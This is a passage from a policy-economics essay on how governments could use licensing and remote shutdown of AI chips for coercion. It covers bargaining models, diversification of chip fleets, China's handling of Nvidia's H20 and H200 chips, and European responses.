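Unlike a military strike, which happens once, a licence has to be renewed repeatedly. If licences are quarterly, the coercer has eight chances in two years to refuse a country that has complied. If the risk of refusal is 3 per cent each time, the chance of at least one refusal over two years is about 22 per cent. If the risk is 8 per cent each time, the chance is about 49 per cent. A coercer therefore needs to be only slightly unreliable for q to reach the values of 0.2 and 0.5 used in the table.

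A distrusted coercer might gain leverage by issuing longer licences. With an 8 per cent risk at every renewal and p at 0.6, quarterly licences support a demand of about $240 million. An 18-month licence is renewed only once in two years, so q falls to 0.08. Even with S down to $600 million, the target would then accept a demand of up to $312 million. This holds only if each renewal decision adds its own risk. If the risk comes from relations slowly getting worse, fewer renewals would help much less.

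The most common reason for a coercer to cut off a country that had complied is probably that the coercer also wants something else. According to Pauly, South Africa's leaders in the 1980s saw little point in giving way on nuclear weapons because they expected economic sanctions to continue over apartheid. A chip licence could be drawn into other disputes just as easily, since a government could withhold the same signature over smuggling, trade quarrels or military tension. Pauly suggests attaching a separate punishment to each demand. A government could announce, for instance, that smuggling would affect only the smuggler's licences.

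Even if a country gives in to a president's threat, other people may be able to impose the punishment. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. In 2023 the United States released $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money in exchange for five detained Americans, then had Qatar freeze it again after Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. If Congress could forbid licence renewals for a country, that country would have less reason to trust a president's promise to renew them.

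A target may also fear what complying would reveal. To meet a demand about a secret data centre, it would first have to admit that the data centre exists, which could provoke a harsher demand. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, American and British officials showed the Libyans intelligence they already had, so that a confession would reveal little. Surveillance through chips could help a coercer in the same way, by letting it prove that it already knew where the chips were. Libya's experience also gives targets reason to doubt that assurances will last, because eight years after the deal, American and British air power helped to overthrow the leader who had made it.

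A successful threat also encourages the coercer to ask for more, which Drezner admits his early work overlooked. As financial sanctions became more powerful, governments used them more often and for more ambitious purposes. A country deciding whether to give in to the first threat against its chips would have to consider whether doing so would lead to more demands.

### Why allies concede more than adversaries

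Drezner explains the contrast between Iraq and Israel by arguing that a target looks beyond the present dispute. A country that expects many more conflicts with the coercer worries that a concession now will weaken it in the next one. Allies expect fewer and pay more attention to the immediate harm. He therefore expects coercers to threaten adversaries readily but get little, and to get more from the allies they rarely threaten. His own statistical tests, reported in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), strongly supported this.

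The model can include this worry as an extra cost of complying. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, an ally without this worry would accept a demand of up to $840 million. An adversary that values the damage to its position in later disputes at $500 million would accept only up to $340 million.

Cebul and colleagues argue more simply that a target may resist because it expects the coercer to return with intolerable demands whether or not it gives in now. The two explanations call for different remedies. A coercer can compensate a target that fears being weaker later, for instance with money or a security guarantee. But as Pauly points out, a bribe won't persuade a target that expects punishment anyway. That target needs evidence of the coercer's restraint, which takes years to build up.

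The states most likely to yield to an American chip threat are friendly states, which the United States has the least reason to threaten. They are also likely to own more American chips than China does. If the United States ever used its authority over chip updates for coercion, the successful cases might well be quiet disputes with these states over matters such as a telecoms contract or an export rule.

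### What the coercer would lose

The first loss from carrying out a threat would be in chip sales. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders. That rule restricted only new sales to one country, whereas locking chips that a customer had already bought would alarm buyers in other countries too. If a vendor sold $200 billion of chips a year abroad and nervous customers cut their orders by just 2 per cent, it would lose $4 billion a year, nearly twice the harm to the target in the example.

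The coercer could also do more damage than it meant to. Drezner notes that American measures under Trump threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and China's ZTE, which the administration had neither expected nor intended. The administration eased the pressure on both. Each such retreat makes the next target more likely to expect the coercer to back down.

The worst consequence of threatening China would probably be retaliation. China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machinery. On 4 April 2025, days after Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week in May. The United States responded with its own restrictions, including one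 on chip-design software. It lifted that restriction in July under a deal in which China would approve rare-earth exports again.

In October 2025 China went further and claimed control over some foreign-made goods that contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

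China's threat met most of the model's conditions for success. New mines and refineries take years to build, so the potential loss was large, and the American restrictions that Beijing wanted removed were specific enough for Washington to lift. China also maintained the threat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Beijing was limiting export licences for American manufacturers to six months, which works much like an expiring licence on a chip.

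China could retaliate by withholding magnets, but that would not keep its data centres running. Schelling observed that the power to hurt, unlike military strength, does not usually cancel out the other side's power to hurt. It does affect the other side's willingness to use that power. If fear of a magnet shortage cut the chance that Washington would carry out its threat from 0.6 to 0.3, the largest demand China would accept (with q at 0.2) would fall from $840 million to $210 million. Most American allies have no comparable means of retaliation, although the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

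### Threatening firms or governments

A state that licenses each chip separately can choose whom to threaten. Washington could tell a foreign data-centre company to drop a Chinese supplier, or tell the company's government to require the company to do so. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice.

Suppose a small country's banks would lose $100 million a year without American chips. Its phone companies would lose only $30 million, and they gain $50 million a year from Huawei equipment that Washington wants removed. If Washington threatens only the phone companies, they will keep the equipment, because it is worth more to them than the chips. If Washington threatens to cut off the whole country, the government risks losing $130 million a year to protect $50 million, so it will probably order the phone companies to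 remove the equipment. Threatening the government lets Washington use the banks' dependence on American chips to change what the phone companies do.

Firms are a better target than the government when each firm's choice affects the others. Suppose the Huawei equipment is worth $50 million to the phone companies while all of them use it, but only $25 million once most have dropped it. A phone company that expects the others to give in has no reason to hold out, because it would risk its share of $30 million to protect its share of $25 million. The government would be harder to persuade because it would count the full $50 million that the companies lose together. But if the phone companies expect each other to refuse, the equipment keeps its full value and refusing makes sense for all of them.

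Clayton and colleagues' model does not account for governments that act in advance to protect their firms, or for the possibility that firms that comply may still lose access. Firms are also limited in what they can concede. A data-centre company can drop a customer or a supplier, but it cannot change its country's policy on Taiwan.

A government may value a foreign-policy success more than a chip vendor's revenue, but the vendor bears most of the lost sales. This makes the vendor reluctant to cut off good customers, so the threat is less believable. A vendor that wants to sell the target another $1 billion of chips can also make more believable promises than the government can.

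Caution can make a vendor stricter than its government requires, as it apparently did when Microsoft cut off Nayara. If a cautious chip vendor refused to renew licences for a customer that had already met Washington's demands, Washington's next assurance would be harder to believe.

### Whether the threat is too costly to use

A sceptic could argue that no sensible government would lock another country's chips when it has so much to lose, and that targets know this. The argument is fairly convincing for demands on the largest targets. Even with a perfect assurance, the country in the example would accept a $1 billion demand only if it thought the chance of a cut-off was nearly one-half. Few American presidents would make a cut-off seem that likely to a country that could retaliate as China can.

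A threat can still be useful even if it is unlikely to be carried out. Schelling points out, in a passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *Nations have been known to bluff*, that how badly carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener need not matter much, provided the other side believes the threat. His example is a pedestrian who stops trucks by walking into a busy road against the light.

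The model supports him for small demands. A country that sees a 0.1 chance of a cut-off if it refuses, and is certain that compliance would keep its chips running, will accept a demand of up to $210 million. The coercer could get the same amount if the country saw a 0.6 chance of a cut-off if it refused and a 0.5 chance if it complied. A coercer that has never used the power may seem to be bluffing, but its restraint also makes its assurance easier to believe. Using the power once would make its next threat more credible and its next assurance less credible, so it could end up with no more leverage than before.

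There is little evidence that threats work when they are never carried out. Obama administration officials have claimed that the threat of removing all Russian banks from SWIFT stopped Russia from expanding its war in Ukraine after 2014. Drezner, in a chapter posted by Tufts University, finds the claim hard to verify and says any such deterrence was short-lived. The effect of a chip threat would be at least as hard to trace. A government that dropped a Chinese supplier after a private warning would probably say it had found a better price, and the United States would have no reason to contradict it.

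## Why buyers pay to depend less on a dominant supplier

A threat to stop renewing chip licences works on chips the target already owns. A government or company can foresee such a threat before it orders anything, and may accept weaker or more expensive chips to have less to lose later. Anti-coercion policy means costly steps a state takes in advance to depend less on a possible coercer. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger work out when such steps are worthwhile and what happens when every country takes them. Their main example is payment services, but the argument applies to any industry where size brings advantages. They extend it to artificial intelligence in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), written for an IMF magazine.

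### Governments move first

The model has three stages. First, every government taxes, subsidises or bans what its own firms buy, and it cannot change these policies later. Second, one dominant state makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which they meet its demands or lose access to its products. It can demand money, changes in what the firms buy, or political concessions. Third, the firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

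Suppose a Brazilian bank earns $100 million a year with access to American payment services and would earn $60 million with only a domestic service. Washington can make demands that cost the bank up to $40 million, and in the model it always takes the full amount. The bank ends up with $60 million whether it accepts or refuses, so its government has good reason to care more about the $60 million than the $100 million. If a subsidy for the domestic service raised the lower figure to $70 million and cut the higher one to $90 million, the bank would keep $10 million more, although the bank and Washington together would have $10 million less to divide.

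The dominant state wants the widest possible gap between the two figures, so it encourages foreigners to use its service and discourages them from using local ones. In an appendix, Clayton and colleagues consider a dominant state that wants political favours, such as votes at the United Nations. A sole seller would normally charge well above cost, but this one charges less because a buyer that profits more from the product will concede more to keep it. It even sells below cost if the favours are worth more to it than the target loses by granting them. A very low price for chips that need foreign licences is therefore not necessarily good news for the buyer, although a discount could also have more innocent reasons.

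### How protection spreads

Like SWIFT, the American service is useful because so many banks use it. Its wide use makes it efficient but also hard to leave, because each domestic alternative stays small and therefore works poorly.

In the simplest version of the model, each government responds by banning the American service and subsidising its own. It loses nothing, since the US government would have taken every gain from the shared service anyway, and each bank that moves to the domestic service improves it. But when one country leaves, the American service becomes less useful to those that remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Every foreign country ends up worse off than if nobody could coerce it, and the dominant state has no power left because nobody depends on it.

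They describe this result as stark, and in their general model countries may withdraw only partly. But in that model, a government's best policy is to do nothing if scale brings no advantages and prices do not change. A firm that lost the American product could then buy as much of the alternative as it liked on the usual terms, whatever it had bought before.

AI chips fall between these cases. Data centres, unlike banks, can switch suppliers independently, so the loop should be weaker than in payments. Chip makers still benefit from scale, because designing a chip costs about the same whether they sell a thousand or a million, and a chip's software improves as more programmers use it. The model assumes that each country switches to its own national alternative. If India and Brazil bought the same independent chip instead, each would make it better for the other, and leaving the dominant supplier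 would waste less.

Countries could also agree on how much protection each needs. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models governments that state targets for their strategic industries and can sign a trade agreement. In that model, one set of targets prevents coercion while restricting trade as little as possible. But a government could still cheat with hidden subsidies.

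### Why a dominant state might limit itself

A dominant state that takes everything it can from foreign customers ends up with nothing, because they leave before it makes any demands. Clayton and colleagues prove that it does better if it can bind itself to take only a small share of what foreign firms earn. If Washington could never take more than 5 per cent, the Brazilian bank would pay $5 million and keep $95 million, and Brazil would have no reason to ban the service. Governments in this version still tax the American service, but Washington uses its remaining influence to undo the tax, so firms use the service as much as they would if nobody could coerce them. The result holds only if the service is good enough for its price that firms prefer paying the 5 per cent to losing access.

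On this view, bodies such as the IMF and the World Trade Organization serve American interests even when their rules restrain the United States. Clayton and colleagues suggest that Xi and Trump feel less bound by such rules than their predecessors did, and that this helps explain the recent surge in threats and the rush to guard against them.

The proof assumes that the promise is binding, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice. A buyer choosing chips needs a longer-lasting assurance than a target in a crisis does, because it must trust the supplier's government to show restraint for the whole life of the chips, possibly under a president not yet elected.

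### Estimates of American and Chinese power

To measure power, Clayton and colleagues estimate how much profit a country's producers would lose if the dominant state stopped selling to them. They combine 2019 data on trade in goods, trade in services and domestic production with estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers switch suppliers. An elasticity of 6 means that if the price of one country's product rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, purchases of it fall by about 6 per cent relative to the other. They use 6 for goods and non-financial services, and 1.78 for finance, where good substitutes are scarcer. They assume that domestic products replace foreign ones only half as easily as foreign products replace one another.

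The table gives some of their results in log points. Small values are close to percentages, but a loss of 37.2 log points is about 31 per cent. The last column adds US allies, including the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Target | US alone | of which finance | China alone | of which finance | US with allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 25.7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 37.2 |
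| Singapore | 6.2 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 34.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | ally |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| India | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| China | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | – | 4.2 |
| United States | – | – | 1.0 | 0.1 | – |

These are losses of profit, which makes up roughly a fifth of national income in the model, so Mexico would lose a little under 3 per cent of its income.

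Clayton and colleagues conclude that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. The figures clearly support the claim about China. The claim about the United States needs qualifying, because finance supplies more than half of US power over only four of the 36 countries they list. Finance does contribute far more than its size would suggest, since it makes up only about 5 per cent of countries' total spending on average. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity used for finance. In slides for a 2024 version of the paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) used 1.3 instead of 1.78, which would make the loss from a given cut-off around two and a half times as large.

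The American coalition has much more power than the United States alone, which suggests that allied cooperation is very valuable to Washington. It also means that a buyer may gain little by switching from an American supplier to a Dutch or Japanese one.

The estimates describe the medium run, when firms have fully rearranged their purchases after a cut-off. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, study the first shock. In their model, prices are fixed and buyers compete for what the remaining suppliers can already produce. They cut trade between 3,160 pairs of countries, one pair at a time. Mexico or Canada loses about a tenth of its economic activity in a break with the United States, while the United States loses about 1 per cent or less.

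The two studies even disagree about whether the United States or China has more power over the other. Clayton and colleagues estimate that China could hurt American producers slightly more than the United States could hurt Chinese ones, while Bhattathiripad and Veetil find the United States stronger. One likely reason is that Clayton and colleagues count only lost supplies, whereas Bhattathiripad and Veetil model a halt to trade in both directions, so China also loses its American customers.

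### Why the last few per cent of control matter most

Power rises slowly with market share at first and very steeply near full control. In the standard model, a buyer spreads its spending across suppliers whose products are imperfect substitutes. If suppliers with a combined share *w* of that spending disappear, the cost of getting the same benefit from the rest is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *w*))^(1 / (*s* − 1))

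where *s*, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1. The logarithm of this is −ln(1 − *w*) / (*s* − 1), a convenient measure of the loss. The figures below are illustrations of the formula and do not come from data on chips.

| Share lost | −ln(1 − *w*) | Cost multiplied by, if *s* = 2 | Cost multiplied by, if *s* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.29 | 1.3 | 1.06 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 1.7 | 1.11 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 5 | 1.38 |
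| 95% | 3.00 | 20 | 1.82 |

When the supplier's share falls from 95 to 80 per cent, the value in the second column drops by 1.39. An equal fall from 40 to 25 per cent lowers it by only 0.22, about a sixth as much.

This is exactly the expression that Clayton and colleagues use for a basket of imports. Their full formula also allows for domestic products. For one sector, the loss of profit is

4*a* × ln(1 − *m* + *m*(1 − *w*)^((*h* − 1) / (*s* − 1))) / (1 − *h*)

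Here *a* is the sector's share of the country's spending, *m* is the share of that spending that goes on imports, and *h* is the elasticity between domestic and imported products. The 4 comes from their assumption about returns to scale. When *h* is close to 1, the loss is proportional to the simple expression. With their values for goods (*s* = 6, *h* = 3, and imports at the average 21 per cent), the fall from 95 to 80 per cent matters about three times as much as the fall from 40 to 25, rather than six times. Good domestic products therefore make the curve less steep. Few countries make advanced AI chips, so the simple expression is probably the better guide for most buyers.

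A small alternative supplier also gains little power. Suppose the United States supplies 99 per cent of a country's imports of a product and China 1 per cent. If the split moves to 90 and 10, the measure of American power halves from 4.6 to 2.3, while China's rises from 0.01 to only 0.11. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries can gain a lot of security by diversifying a few critical products, without withdrawing from trade in general.

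Their evidence from Russia is weaker than their arithmetic. In one dataset, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 per cent before 2014 to about 84 per cent. Their estimate of the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. The change in share accounts for a fall of only about a third, and the rest presumably reflects lower Russian spending on foreign finance overall. They admit that the data are inconclusive, and another dataset shows the coalition's share nearly stable. The energy exemptions and high energy prices of 2022 probably protected Russia at least as much as its reduced reliance on coalition finance did.

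### Choosing among three fleets of chips

Suppose the country in the earlier example, whose AI chips would do work worth $100 million a month, has not yet ordered any. Its budget could buy 100 units of computing with leading chips that need foreign licences, or 60 units with weaker chips that no foreign state can lock. If it spent a tenth of the budget on the weaker chips and the rest on leading ones, it would get 96 units.

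The country does its most important work first, so each additional unit of computing adds less value. This example assumes that value grows with the square root of computing, so a quarter of the computing would still provide half the value. All these numbers are invented.

| Fleet | Monthly value in normal times | Monthly value after a cut-off | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All licensed | $100.0m | $0 | $100.0m |
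| Mixed, 90% licensed | $98.0m | $24.5m | $73.5m |
| All independent | $77.5m | $77.5m | $0 |

The mixed fleet provides 2 per cent less value in normal times but cuts the possible loss by more than a quarter. Moving a second tenth of the budget would lower the value by about another 2 per cent but reduce the possible loss by only another $12.2 million a month. As in the formula, the first step away from full dependence reduces the possible loss the most.

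The best choice depends on how likely a serious dispute is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chips last four years and a cut-off would leave them idle for 21 months. Suppose also that in a dispute the country bears the whole loss, either in idle chips or in concessions worth as much. Of these three fleets, the all-licensed one is then best if the chance of a dispute is below about 17 per cent, the mixed one if it is between about 17 and 64 per cent, and the all-independent one if it is higher.

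This gives the supplier's government a commercial reason for restraint. If buyers put the chance of a dispute at 20 per cent, they choose the mixed fleet, and the supplier country's vendors lose a tenth of their sales. The vendors could win back those sales if their government convinced buyers that the chance was below 17 per cent. A government that expected to use its power only rarely would give up little by binding itself to restraint.

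Adding a second vendor does not always make a buyer more independent, since Nvidia's main rivals are American too. Buyers also depend on companies further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC does 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and chipmakers everywhere need ASML's machines to make the finest circuits. A country could therefore be unable to buy more chips even if nobody abroad can lock the ones it owns.

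A mixed fleet also costs more than the table shows, because engineers have to maintain software for two kinds of chip. It protects the country only if the country's most important systems, such as those in hospitals, have been tested on the weaker chips and can run on them.

### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious omission for chips is probably the time needed to build factories. Under the formula, a buyer that loses one supplier can get as much as it wants from the others at the old price. But chip factories take years to build, and existing ones may have no spare capacity when several countries want to switch at once. An alternative supplier with a 10 per cent market share would then offer much less protection than the formula implies, unless the buyer already had the chips. Clayton and colleagues list time to build as a topic for future work.

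Their trade data are also too coarse for this question. Even their detailed estimates group AI chips with all other computers, electronics and optical equipment, and the two sets of elasticities they use give 6.4 and 8.1 for that whole category. Leading AI chips are surely harder to replace than the average camera or printer, so these figures would understate the loss.

The estimates include only commercial profit and omit military value, although the general model lets a dominant state care about foreign activities that threaten it, such as military research. A defence ministry might give up far more than 2 per cent of its computing for chips that are certain to run in a war, or it might refuse to accept weaker chips at all.

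Rapid AI progress could push the decision either way. If a rival's lead compounds, even slightly weaker chips may set a country back by much more than the lost work shown in the table. But if new generations quickly make old chips obsolete, a country that buys licensed chips is exposed for a shorter time and can reconsider sooner.

The model also makes threats too easy to carry out. In it, the dominant state punishes one small firm at a time, at no loss to itself, and the targets cannot retaliate. Locking a whole country's chips would cost the dominant state sales and might bring retaliation, so buyers that expect the supplier's government to hold back need less protection than the model implies. The model includes only one dominant state, while a real buyer can play Washington and Beijing against each other, or come under pressure from both.

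## How China, US allies and other importers have responded

Since politicians in Washington began to discuss tracking American AI chips and switching them off, China has held back purchases and given security as one reason. Most other importers have complained about depending on the United States while ordering more of its chips. These responses are the closest evidence of whether buyers would refuse a chip that needs a foreign government's permission to run, because nobody yet sells a leading AI chip of that kind.

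### The H20 dispute

Nvidia launched the H20 chip for Chinese customers in 2023, after the US government banned sales of its better chips to them (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). The Trump administration blocked the H20 too in April 2025, then lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator noted that some US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It did not name the experts or identify a particular flaw.

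The immediate legal risk to Nvidia was small. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and that the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its products, and other Chinese companies became very cautious about dealing with it.

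Nvidia replied in a statement that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a 5 August blog post that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers.

Nvidia's denial that the H20 contains a backdoor is probably true, since nobody has published evidence of one. But the Chinese regulator's complaint was partly about what Congress might require in future, which the denial doesn't address. A later firmware update might add a remote control function that a chip lacks today, and Nvidia could not promise what American law would require in two years.

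Beijing then discouraged purchases without announcing a ban. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices advising against the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told the largest internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China.

Sales fell sharply as a result. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In the quarter that ended in October, when it again had US permission to sell them, it sold about $50 million, although it had said it could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion.

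### H200s waiting in Hong Kong

The H200 is a much stronger chip, and Chinese makers have not yet matched some of its capabilities. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. The chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, which collects a 25 per cent tariff on them. The US government approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

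Beijing then became the main obstacle to imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. In July officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models.

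Nvidia's accounts confirm that few H200s reached China. The chips brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October, licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. Sales for the two quarters total at most $3.3 billion, or $5,500 each for 600,000 chips. That is far too little for an H200, so either Nvidia had not counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales to China or the anonymous estimate is too high.

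On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in sales for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

This halt followed several changes on the American side, so it should not be counted as a Chinese response. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales after allegations about his personal ties. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that the US had issued new export rules a day before the halt. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) finds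 the new management clearly more cautious about China. Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that national security was changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese chipmakers have taken much of the market that Nvidia has lost in China. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators there in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and four other Chinese makers together had 19 per cent of the market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share was about 95 per cent before the export controls, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI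 chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia cards is hard to reconcile with accounts of so few H200 sales. iFeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not break the figure down by product or say whether it included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. Many of the cards were probably weaker models, and some may have been smuggled.

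### Security fears or support for Chinese chipmakers

Beijing had reasons unrelated to remote control for refusing American chips. It has wanted a domestic chip industry for decades, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and self-reliance. American policy was also unpredictable. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, allowed them again, demanded 15 per cent of the revenue, and then approved a better chip on different terms.

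Pride may also have contributed to China's distrust of the H20. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to get addicted to American technology. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 jumped after such remarks. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster soon called the chip unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, though only the safety complaint relates to backdoors.

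The timing of the summons fits both a security concern and a wish to protect Huawei. The summons followed the introduction of the Chip Security Act in May and a warning from the Ministry of State Security on 21 July that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. It also followed the return of the H20 to the market, and China had no need to protect Huawei from that chip while Washington was blocking it.

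Beijing's choice of data centres is slight evidence that it was acting more to support Chinese chipmakers than to guard against a remote shutdown. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete should remove any foreign ones. A government afraid of a remote shutdown would worry most about data centres already in service, because people depend on them. This guidance concentrated on unfinished ones, where changing supplier costs least and Chinese chipmakers stand to gain the most new orders.

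The rule on training and inference is harder to interpret. Chinese chips are good enough for much inference, so reserving that market for them is sensible industrial policy. A buyer worried about a cut-off would also do this, because losing inference chips stops services that hospitals and companies are using that day, whereas losing training chips delays the next model.

Beijing left H200s in Hong Kong instead of importing them. If it were mainly worried about another American export ban, it would presumably have imported as many chips as it could while sales were legal. The refusal is consistent with either a concern that somebody could lock the chips from abroad, which stockpiling would not prevent, or a concern that imports would take customers away from Huawei.

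Chinese companies seem much less worried than their government. By the end of October 2026, according to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US law keeps out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers pay a large premium for smuggled Blackwells even though these are the chips an American key holder would most like to lock. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Companies bear only their own losses from a shutdown, so a government could reasonably be more cautious.

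Separating Beijing's motives requires an event that changes one of them but not the others, and the defence bill may soon provide it. If the bill makes location checks compulsory and Beijing then stops the RTX Pro orders while Chinese chips are still scarce, that would be good evidence that security fears are behind Beijing's limits. If Beijing relaxes its limits whenever Huawei cannot meet demand and tightens them when Huawei has chips to spare, industrial policy is the better explanation.

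Nvidia could test China's motives more directly by offering to let the Chinese owner of a chip hold the only key for changing its rules, and to let Chinese engineers inspect the firmware. The Chinese government would value this offer if it mainly feared remote control, but would have little use for it if it mainly wanted customers for Huawei.

Present evidence suggests that Beijing's larger motive is to support Chinese chipmakers. Fear of remote control also appears to be a real motive, but a secondary one that matters most for government and military users. Washington's debate about tracking gave Beijing a respectable reason for a policy it already wanted, and probably made that policy easier to justify to Chinese companies that would rather have bought from Nvidia.

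### The tiered framework and its withdrawal

In January 2025, American allies feared that they might not get enough chips. The Biden administration, in its last week, published the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and some twenty other countries could buy no advanced chips. Each of the remaining countries, well over a hundred, could buy at most about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027.

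A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and security standards. Individual companies could also get much larger allowances if they met American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and ownership. The framework offered more computing to buyers who accepted more supervision, as advocates of governed chips also propose. But it used inspections and paperwork, and would not have let anyone stop a chip from working after delivery.

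Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group, including Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said it was in America's own interest for the EU to buy American chips without limits. Polish ministers protested, and an Indian industry association warned that the caps could delay large data centres. These complaints were all about getting too few American chips, and none objected to depending on them.

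Nvidia called the framework misguided. Microsoft's Brad Smith wrote in February that it would push countries in the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. Both companies had a lot to lose from the caps, so their forecasts deserve some caution, but enforcing the caps would have shown whether they were right.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The department said that the rules would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because the caps were never enforced, there are no purchases that could show whether they would have driven buyers to China. The episode does show that governments resent a visibly inferior status. Chip licences could provoke the same resentment if Washington gave some countries longer terms than others.

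### European plans and European orders

Since then European governments have talked constantly about technological sovereignty, and some of the talk has become policy. In April 2025 the European Commission published a plan for up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund for them. It also promised a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. That October it began scoring bidders for one of its own cloud contracts partly on their exposure to foreign law.

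In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a cybersecurity law that would let the EU exclude "high-risk" suppliers from critical networks. The text names no country, but most observers took the targets to be the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The EU's most forceful proposal about foreign control of hardware was therefore aimed at China rather than the United States.

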